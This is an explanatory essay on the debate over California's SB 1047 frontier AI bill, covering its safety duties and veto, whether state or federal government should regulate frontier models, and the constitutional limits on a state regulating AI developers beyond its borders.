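# State and federal authority to regulate frontier AI in the debate over California's SB 1047

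## The bill, the parties and the two levels of government

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies developing the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a narrow class of dangers: weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and disasters of similar size.

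Much of the debate over SB 1047 was about the duties it would impose, but the two sides also disagreed about which level of government should impose such duties. In the United States, Congress makes federal law and each of the fifty states has its own legislature. Opponents said regulation should be left to the federal government, because companies offer a frontier model to the whole country at once and a pandemic or a failed power grid would affect more than one state. Supporters answered that Congress had passed no law on the subject and that California could pass one.

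### What the bill would have required

The version that reached Newsom, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. They also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation counts every year, while the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the drafters adapted the computing threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI.

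Everything in the bill turned on "critical harm", which covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
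- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Only the item on infrastructure had any tie to California, because the bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have "in the state".

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement covered only the training run and the copies that the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full one on request. It also had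 to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

From 2026, the bill would also have required a developer to hire an outside auditor each year and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

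The attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could have issued injunctions even if no harm had occurred.

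The Board of Frontier Models would have voted on rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency drafted on computing thresholds, audits and the prevention of critical harms. It would not have approved the models themselves. Its nine members, five of them chosen by the governor, were to come from the open-source community, the AI industry, academia and several fields of safety expertise.

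Several clauses of SB 1047 dealt directly with the federal government. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside it, which the Trump administration replaced in 2025 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). California's own audit rules and guidance would have had to be consistent with what those two federal bodies issued. A developer's duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the whole chapter did "not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The preemption clause added very little, because federal law would have prevailed anyway. The clauses on NIST would have had more effect, because they would have let California enforce some federal technical advice that was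 otherwise nonbinding.

### From outline to veto

Wiener first set out the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, an "intent bill" that announced planned legislation but imposed no duties, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

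The early version was much stricter. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it in April, a developer would have had to determine before training whether it could exclude hazardous capabilities in the model, and certify the result under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. That office would also have written safety standards. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill in June, its staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and created no licensing regime, although the bill still included the division.

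Wiener made most of his concessions in August. Bustamante, in a European legal bulletin, dates Wiener's main amendments to 15 August and attributes them to advice from industry. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a weaker standard of "reasonable care". The legislative tracking site LegiPlex lists amendments to the text on 19 and 22 August.

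The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. Eight more senators voted against the bill than in May, although it had since lost its harshest parts. It went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

People often cite the veto in arguments about federal authority. Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for it in his message to the Senate. First, he objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so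 applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. Second, he objected to the evidence behind the bill, writing that he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Neither reason concerns the division of power between California and Washington, on which Newsom agreed with Wiener. He said he disagreed with anyone who thought that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he said, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, which suggests he did not think the states should stay out. The message mentions that AISI was developing guidance on national security risks,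 which a reader could take as a hint to wait for federal science, but it is hard to read as conceding authority to Washington.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office welcomed Newsom's agreement that California had a role but rejected nearly everything else in his veto message. California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

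### Who wanted which level of government

The main parties took these positions on the level of government in 2024:

- Wiener wanted California to act because of what he called Congress's "continuing paralysis" on technology, and Kohler reports that he would have welcomed a strong federal law that overrode his own.
- Newsom thought that California had a role and might have to go alone.
- OpenAI, a developer the bill would have covered, wrote that frontier regulation must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level".
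- Anthropic, another such developer, thought that federal action might be best in theory and doubted that it would come in time.
- Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and reached beyond California's borders.
- CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, held that the federal government was already dealing with the issue appropriately and that the bill would add to a fragmenting set of rules.
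- Eight of California's Democrats in the US House of Representatives urged a veto, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote that on this subject states should defer to Congress.

Anthropic wrote two letters about the bill, a month apart, and they differ. In the first, sent to the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered support only if the legislature amended the bill. It preferred federal regulation for one topic, the use of AI in military and intelligence work, because the federal government is responsible for foreign and defense policy, but it did not ask California to leave frontier safety to Congress. It also wanted the rules on cloud customers removed, partly because they duplicated federal ones. Its other objections were to the bill's design, which it said allowed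 too much enforcement before any harm had occurred and created a state agency with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models.

By 21 August the amendments had met many of these complaints. In a letter to Newsom, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of it (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that catastrophic risks relate to national security and "might be best handled at the federal level", but the company feared that Congress would not act in time, and it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. California could meanwhile draw on the guidance that AISI was likely to produce. Anthropic therefore preferred federal action but argued for letting the state go ahead. When it endorsed SB 53 the next year, Anthropic (2025) again said that the federal level was the best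 place for frontier safety, and that AI progress would not wait for Washington.

CalChamber published its objections in April and Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter on 2 August, so both were criticizing versions of the bill that never reached the governor. CalChamber's objection that a Frontier Model Division would devise tests at odds with federal ones became much weaker after amendments removed the division and required state guidance to be consistent with NIST's. The amendments did not address the constitutional objections. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that the bill did not limit its duties to developers doing business in California, and neither did the final text.

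Wiener was willing to let federal law override SB 1047, so he and OpenAI disagreed less than the heated debate suggests. Both could have signed a statement in favor of strong federal rules, but they would have disagreed about what California should do until those rules existed.

### The constitutional terms

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the police power. Despite its name, this is a general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of a state's people. Massachusetts used it to let towns require smallpox vaccination, and the US Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1905. A state that wants to regulate a danger to its residents can start from this power without permission from Congress.

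Congress needs a power listed in the Constitution to regulate AI, and the obvious one is the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce among the states. The clause is broad enough that Congress used it in 1964 to forbid racial discrimination in hotels that served interstate travelers. Few people in the debate over SB 1047 doubted that Congress could regulate companies that sell AI models nationwide.

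Courts have also read the Commerce Clause as limiting the states even where Congress has passed nothing, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Its core is a ban on protectionism. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that barred most out-of-state waste from the state's landfills. A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under Pike balancing, a test from a 1970 case, if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had tried to make a melon grower pack its crop in the state instead of at its existing plant just across the California border. Andreessen Horowitz relied on this test against SB 1047, calling the burdens "tremendous" and the benefits to California close to nil. Because the limit protects a power that belongs to Congress, Congress can allow state laws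 that courts would otherwise strike down.

When valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law prevails because the Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". In 1819, for example, the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not tax a bank that Congress had chartered. The displacement of state law by valid federal law is called preemption, and it can happen in several ways.

Express preemption happens when Congress writes it into a statute, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Field preemption applies without such wording when a court finds that federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, but it let stand a California moratorium on new reactors because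 the state's reasons were economic. Conflict preemption is narrower and removes a state rule only where a company cannot comply with both state and federal law, or where the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In 2000 the Court rejected a claim under local injury law that a carmaker should have installed airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of restraints.

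In 2024 there was no federal statute on the safety of frontier models to preempt SB 1047, though Congress might pass one later. Constitutional objections to the bill therefore had to rest mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause and on the limits to a state's territorial reach.

### Questions that the debate ran together

The claim that frontier AI "belongs at the federal level" can mean that California lacks the legal authority to regulate it, that California would regulate it less well than the federal government, or that Congress should override whatever California does. The word "competence" makes these claims easier to confuse, because lawyers use it to mean a government's legal authority over a subject and most people use it to mean fitness to do a job.

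Whether California may regulate frontier AI is a question of constitutional law for the courts. Of the parties above, only Andreessen Horowitz argued it at any length. If the firm was right, the bill would have been void regardless of its merits. Showing that the firm was wrong would establish only that California had the power to pass the bill.

Whether California is the better regulator depends on expertise, incentives, burdens on other states, and time. OpenAI addressed this question when it appealed to national security and US competitiveness, as did CalChamber when it raised fears of fragmentation. Lofgren and Eshoo also addressed it in their letter. They recalled fighting in Congress to protect California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from federal preemption, but asked the state to defer this time because the federal interest was substantial. Their request makes sense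 only if the state had the power to act. After the veto, Lofgren again argued about who ought to act, saying that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

Congress decides whether to displace state law, and the answers to the other questions do not settle whether it should. It can override a state law that is constitutional and works well, or leave a clumsy one in place. Whether it should override a law depends a good deal on what would replace it. Wiener was prepared to give way to a strong federal statute, but that does not commit him to giving way to a weak one. The Supremacy Clause does not require Congress to replace the rules it removes. Someone who thinks federal regulators would do the job better still has to ask whether a given preemption bill would have them regulate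 or would only stop the state from doing so.

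## Which developers California could reach, and why so many are there

Whether California had the authority to regulate frontier AI depends partly on which developers it was trying to regulate, and SB 1047 left that unclear. A state can have a connection with an AI developer, which lawyers call a nexus, because the company is based there, trains the model there, or offers the model to people there. These can be three different states, as when a company based in San Francisco rents computers in Texas and sells to customers in Ohio.

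A state's ground for jurisdiction affects what it can reasonably demand. The state where a company is based has a good claim to protect employees who report dangers and to require a senior officer to certify the company's conduct. The state that hosts the computers can regulate the data center. A state whose residents merely use the model has an obvious interest in whether it is safe to release, but a weaker claim to supervise engineering done elsewhere. SB 1047 imposed duties on all of these subjects without tying any of them to a particular ground.

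### The missing nexus

In the final text, the California Legislature defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model". Fine-tuning counted as initial training if it cost enough. A "person" could be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group. Neither these definitions nor the main duties mentioned California, and the duties applied wherever the developer trained or released its model. The rules for large computing clusters likewise applied to any "person that operates a computing cluster".

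The bill's only geographical test was in its definition of critical infrastructure, which depended on whether damage would affect people in California. A power line in Oregon could have counted if California's grid relied on it. The definition helped determine which disasters the bill covered, but it did not limit who counted as a developer, so a lab in Texas or Paris could qualify on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

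In its 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the bill did not state what connection to California a developer must have to be covered. By the firm's account, Wiener had claimed that the bill would reach developers outside the state. The firm replied that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so without a stated connection the bill would not bind outside developers, and a company could escape it by moving.

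Nine days later, Wiener (2024) gave his own view in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to Representative Lofgren, who had written to him against the bill. He told her that the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was located. A company that trained its model elsewhere would escape them only if it did no business in "the fifth largest economy in the world". This is a sensible test, and other California laws use it, including the state's 2018 privacy act. But the text of SB 1047 did not include it, and the legislature amended the bill twice after Wiener's letter without adding it.

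Andreessen Horowitz made two arguments that a lawyer could offer as alternatives but that could not both be right. If courts would have confined the bill to California, the firm's complaint that it reached too far loses most of its force. If the bill did reach everywhere, no developer could have avoided it by moving to Texas.

### How a court might have read the silence

Under the presumption against extraterritorial application, courts interpreting a statute assume that the legislature meant it to apply only within its own territory, unless the legislature made a broader intention clear or they can reasonably infer one from the law's purpose and history. Andreessen Horowitz cited two California cases. In 1916, the state's Supreme Court refused to apply California's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. In 2020, an appeal court held that California labor law did not cover a nonresident's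 work in other states, even though the employee sometimes worked in California. A legislature can overcome the presumption with one clear sentence, but it cannot override the constitutional limits on a state's reach.

On the narrowest reading, SB 1047 would have covered only training inside California. The bill defined a developer by the act of training, and many of its duties applied before training began. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office about his 2023 outline bill, also fits this reading, since it described a framework for the safe development of AI models "within its borders". A court would probably have given little weight to a press release about a different bill.

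A court could have relied on the bill's purpose to support Wiener's wider reading. A model trained in Texas is as dangerous to Californians as the same model trained in San Jose, so a law that covered only training in California would have given them little protection. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally. Wiener's letter would have offered limited support, because California courts look for the intention of the whole legislature and generally discount one member's account of it.

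A court could also have asked, for each duty in the bill, where the regulated act takes place, which looks like the most defensible course. A company that offers a model to Californians is acting at least partly in California, so a rule on that offer raises no problem under the presumption. A safety protocol that a Texas company writes in Texas, before it has anything to sell, is harder to describe as Californian conduct. But the duties were meant to work together, since the tests before release were supposed to follow the protocol written before training.

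### Four developers

A San Francisco lab would have gained very little by moving only its computers to Texas, because the engineers who start the training run, write the safety protocol and decide on release would still have been in California. The lab would have escaped SB 1047 only if a court had decided that training takes place where the chips are. The operator of the Texas data center had a better case that it was exempt from its own duties, such as checking the customer's identity.

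Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about whether SB 1047 could reach a Texas lab that serves Californians. Wiener would have applied every duty because the lab does business in California, while on the firm's reading none would have applied. If a court had considered each duty separately, the attorney general could have acted when the lab offered Californians a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but would have had trouble penalizing it for a poor protocol written in Austin. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because labs usually offer the same model everywhere, and Texans would also get the model that a lab had made safe enough for California.

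Suppose the Texas lab now blocks Californians from using its model. If California's authority comes from the lab offering the model to Californians, the block ends it. Under Wiener's test the authority might continue, because the test depends on whether the company does business in California, wherever its model is offered. A company that kept its new model out of California but still sold advertising or office software there would have owed every duty for that model. Only a company with no Californian business would have been free of the bill. Californians would have remained exposed in either case, since someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack California's power grid.

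The last case is a foreign lab that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that let anyone with enough computing power run it. Posting the weights online makes the model available for public use in California, so the lab met SB 1047's definitions. It is doubtful that a lab with no office, customers or income in California does business there. Enforcement would have been a bigger problem. The attorney general would have needed a foreign court's help to collect a penalty from a company with no property in California, and courts rarely help collect another government's penalties. No order could have recalled files that people had already copied. California could more easily have reached local companies that built on the weights. A company that fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale would have become a developer itself.

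### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act define their reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) did not settle which developers the state could reach. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but neither definition mentions California. The heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, no matter where they earned it.

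SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. This requirement is much easier to justify for a company in San Francisco than for one in Texas whose only connection to California is that Californians use a different model it makes.

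New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, requires a connection to the state. It covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as quoted in IRMI's insurance guide *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that California's SB 53 may apply outside California because it has no such express limit. The firm also notes that New York, unlike California, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must list, among other things,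 each of the developer's offices in New York, and the penalty for not filing can reach $1,000 a day.

New York's act applies based on a model's connection to the state, so a lab that keeps a model entirely out of New York has no duties under the act for that model, however much else it sells there. But "in part" sets a low bar, and one business customer in Buffalo may be enough to meet it. The word "operating" could extend the act further, because the clause does not specify who has to operate the model. If a New Yorker downloads a foreign lab's weights and runs them, the act might cover that lab. Once the act covers a model, the developer's framework and reports must address the whole model, including tests in other states. A court could rely on the clause to determine the reach the legislature intended, but would still have to decide how much of that reach the Constitution permits.

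### The concentration of developers in California

Developers outside California would matter less to this dispute if nearly all developers were in the state. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that he took seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry. He attributed the state's lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. California also has an unusually large supply of venture capital, and it refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. Engineers can therefore leave one lab and start another nearby, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

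Newsom gave no source for the figure, but it matches a count of the 2024 Forbes AI 50, an annual magazine list, that supporters of SB 1047 were using on the day of the veto. The list is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. Forbes (2026) says the selection for its 2026 edition began with nominations and was limited to promising, privately held companies. The California Governor's Office (2025) also specified "privately held" companies when it repeated the claim on 22 September 2025. A list of private companies leaves out Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The AI 50 also includes many companies that SB 1047 would never have covered. Data Phoenix's *Forbes released its sixth annual AI 50* reports that the 2024 list included OpenAI and Anthropic alongside makers of image generators, voice software and legal tools. The copy in Baselight's *Forbes AI50–2024* includes Anduril, a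 defense hardware maker in Costa Mesa.

The number has also changed over time. The California Governor's Office (2024) claimed 35 of the 50 in June 2024, and Newsom claimed 32 three months later. The claim was 33 on 22 September 2025 and 32 a week later, in the release announcing the signing of SB 53.

Still, the conclusion people drew from the figure holds up, and if anything it is stronger for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. The rest of the industry is more spread out. California had only 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

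This concentration makes California's authority far more effective, because the state can regulate most American frontier developers as its own residents, without settling whether it can also reach a lab in Texas. For supporters of SB 1047, that is a practical reason to act. The concentration does not expand the authority itself. California may regulate a company in San Francisco because the company is there, even if it is the only one.

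Opponents find the same fact alarming because legislators who answer to one state's voters would set terms for an industry that serves the whole country. OpenAI noted that California is home to "AI's biggest players" and concluded that federal rules should protect the country's lead. Both inferences are reasonable. The concentration of developers gives California considerable power to regulate them, but its legislators don't represent everyone who uses their models, and the state's stake in the industry may distort its incentives.

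### Would developers have left?

California could also lose its AI companies. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI quoted the warning two weeks later and added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Andreessen Horowitz thought the risk was especially serious because SB 1047 regulated development itself, even if the developer never sold the model.

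Incorporating elsewhere would have done almost nothing to put a developer beyond California's reach. Many Californian companies are already incorporated in Delaware, and reincorporating does not move their offices, computers or customers. Moving the headquarters is a more serious possibility. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Tesla's move to Austin, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's to Houston and Apple's billion-dollar campus in North Carolina, and noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023. These examples show that large technology companies can move or expand elsewhere, but none was a response to an AI safety law. Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to save costs and recruit staff.

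Wiener answered that people had wrongly made the same prediction about California's privacy law, and he called it a "tired argument" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Fortune). That precedent gives his answer some support, although a privacy law does not normally prevent a company from releasing its main product. He also said that a company would still owe the duties after it moved. That depends on what connection to California triggers the duties, which the bill did not specify. If doing business in the state is enough, a company that moved to Texas would pay for the move and still owe them. If Andreessen Horowitz was right about the presumption, moving might have worked. A clear statement of the bill's reach would therefore have done more to discourage departures than any reassurance from Wiener.

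Opponents had a better precedent for withholding in Meta, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release an advanced model in the European Union. Both Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz cited the decision. The EU has more than ten times California's population, so a company willing to forgo it might forgo California too. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple, but the news report in its footnote was about a possible delay, and the law at issue regulated large technology platforms. Withholding would also have been awkward for a lab based in San Francisco. SB 1047 restricted any use beyond training and evaluation, so the lab could not have avoided the bill by keeping a model for its own staff.

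Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. No frontier developer appears to have left California or withheld a model there because of it, which is evidence against the broad claim that any state law on frontier AI would drive developers out. The company counts can't yet test that claim. The California Governor's Office (2025) still said that December that the state had 33 of the top 50 AI companies, but Forbes publishes its list in the spring, so the latest edition predated the law. Future editions will be even less useful because Forbes has shifted the list's focus from the large model developers to start-ups.

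SB 53 is also much lighter than SB 1047. It requires no outside audit or shutdown capability, it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, where SB 1047's could have exceeded $10 million for a first violation. A company that accepts SB 53 might still have left California over SB 1047. Leaving has also become less attractive because New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws too. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the legislators who wrote those laws joined Wiener in asking the leading companies for an agreement on the pace of development.

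## Whether a state may regulate conduct beyond its borders

Even if SB 1047 had clearly stated its reach, it could still have been challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause. Besides Pike balancing, that doctrine includes rules against discriminating against out-of-state business and against regulating conduct outside the state. A court would very probably have found that SB 1047 did not discriminate. The objection that it regulated conduct outside California was stronger, although the Supreme Court had greatly weakened that objection in 2023, the year before the bill.

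### Discrimination against out-of-state business

Discrimination here means favoring a state's own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. Courts look for it in a law's wording, purpose and practical effects. A discriminatory law is almost always void, and the state can save it only by proving that no less discriminatory law would serve a legitimate local purpose. Maine did so in 1986, when it defended a ban on importing live baitfish by showing that they could carry parasites into its waters.

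A state law can be constitutional even if its burden falls entirely on outside companies. Maryland barred companies that produced or refined oil from running gas stations in the state. Nobody produced or refined oil in Maryland, so only outside companies had to give up their stations, and Exxon, which owned 36, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Outside companies that did not produce or refine oil could still run stations there on the same terms as local ones.

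The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, relied heavily on *Exxon* in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). California denies cardroom licenses to anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino business. In cardrooms, customers play poker and similar games against each other. Since California allows casinos only on tribal land, the rule mostly stops cardroom owners from investing in casinos in other states. The owners who sued pointed out that an earlier version of the statute had mentioned only gambling businesses outside California. The court found no protectionism even in that wording, because the state's purpose was to keep out crime and corruption.

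SB 1047 was further from protectionism than either of these laws. Its duties were the same for every developer of a covered model. A protectionist law favors local businesses over outside ones, but SB 1047 put most of its burden on California's own leading companies, and a rival in Texas could argue that it had no duties under the law. Courts also protect outside businesses partly because those businesses have little influence over the legislature that burdens them. The San Francisco labs had plenty of influence, and Anthropic obtained many of the changes it asked for.

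Even in an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that the discrimination test matters little for AI because few recent proposals openly discriminate. They suggested that discrimination could also be subtler, with large companies lobbying for heavy rules that smaller rivals from other states cannot afford. That is possible, but SB 1047 would be weak evidence for it, since the bill would have imposed no duties on a developer until it spent at least $10 million on a single model.

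The result could have been different if emails between legislators had shown that they set the computing threshold to catch one outside company while sparing a local one, or if the bill had exempted developers with a California headquarters. A rule requiring developers to test their models inside California would have been just as suspect, because it would have resembled Arizona's requirement that a grower pack its melons in the state. SB 1047 contained no such exemption or testing rule. If the labs had later left California, the bill's costs would have fallen mainly on out-of-state companies, but under *Exxon* that alone would not have made it discriminatory.

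### The rule against regulating conduct in other states

The rule against extraterritorial regulation grew out of *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), a case about milk prices. New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price and kept out milk from other states unless the farmers there had received the same price. A Vermont farmer who could produce milk more cheaply therefore gained no advantage in New York. The Supreme Court refused to enforce this restriction, which worked much like a tariff.

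*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that required anyone making a takeover bid for a company with certain ties to the state to register the offer there. State officials could block the offer, even for shareholders who lived elsewhere. A majority of the justices struck down the law because its burdens outweighed its benefits. Four of them, one short of a majority, also said that Illinois could not directly regulate transactions that took place wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it.

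The Supreme Court stated the limit most broadly in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required out-of-state beer companies to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. A brewer that cut its price in Massachusetts would have had to cut it in Connecticut too, so the law affected its pricing in both states. The Court struck the law down and wrote that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". It added that the critical question was whether the law's practical effect was to control conduct beyond the state's boundaries.

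For the next three decades, businesses cited these sentences in challenges to many kinds of state law. Taken literally, the sentences would have been a serious threat to SB 1047, because a rule on how a Texas company trains a model in Texas has the practical effect of controlling conduct in Texas.

### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) rejected the literal reading. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers and processors elsewhere would initially bear most of the compliance costs. Two farm industry groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farm production costs by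 9.2%. A trial court dismissed the case before hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court reviewed only whether the groups' allegations, if true, described a violation.

The groups conceded that California treated its own farmers the same way, but argued that earlier cases had established an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, even if the law did not discriminate. No justice accepted this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, reviewed the milk and beer cases and found that in each one a state was trying to take away outsiders' price advantage. He wrote that the broad sentences in those opinions had to be read in that context.

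He also reasoned that the proposed rule would have put much ordinary state legislation in doubt, because many state laws, "maybe most", affect behavior in other states. A state's income tax makes some people move away, and its environmental rules influence where companies build factories. Libel, securities and accident laws also have effects across borders.

The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 but left some limits on a state's reach in place. In a footnote on *Edgar*, the Court said the Illinois statute had "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State", whereas Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. The Court did not settle whether this limit comes from the Commerce Clause or from the equal standing of the states under the Constitution as a whole. It noted that the Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and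 Credit Clause, which requires states to respect each other's laws and judgments, can also restrict a state's reach. The justices disagreed much more about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

### A condition on sale and a duty before training

Proposition 12 and SB 1047 both concerned what a producer does long before a customer sees the product. Proposition 12 affects farms outside California only by banning sales there of pork from pigs kept in narrow crates. An Iowa farmer can keep pigs in such crates without breaking California law as long as he sells the meat elsewhere.

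SB 1047's first duties would have applied before a developer began training a model. If Wiener was right that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, a Texas lab doing business there would have broken the law as soon as it started training without a safety protocol, even if it later abandoned the model or kept it out of California.

California could have relied on *Flynt* to defend applying SB 1047's duties to training outside the state. In that case, the Ninth Circuit upheld a cardroom rule that restricted conduct wholly outside California, investment in casinos elsewhere, as a condition of doing business in the state. California could have described SB 1047's duties in the same way. But the cardroom rule addressed the danger that one kind of gambling business would corrupt another. A lab that offers Californians the same model it trained in Texas fits that pattern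 fairly well. The connection between a lab's local business and its training run is much weaker if it sells Californians only office software.

For a company with no business in California, the bill would have come close to what the Court described in its footnote on *Edgar*. California could have replied that a dangerous model threatens Californians wherever a company trains it. An older rule in the Court's opinion in *Ross* bears on this reply: a state may prosecute a citizen of another state for acts committed elsewhere only if that person meant to cause harm in the state and did cause it. The rule would not have applied directly to SB 1047's civil penalties, but it suggests how a court might have viewed a penalty for lacking a protocol when nobody had been harmed.

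The legislature could have avoided most of this trouble by copying Proposition 12 and forbidding anyone to offer a covered model in California unless the developer had followed a safety protocol from the start of training. A Texas lab that wanted California customers would have had to do the same work, but the law would have regulated an offer made in California. *Ross* strongly supports such a law.

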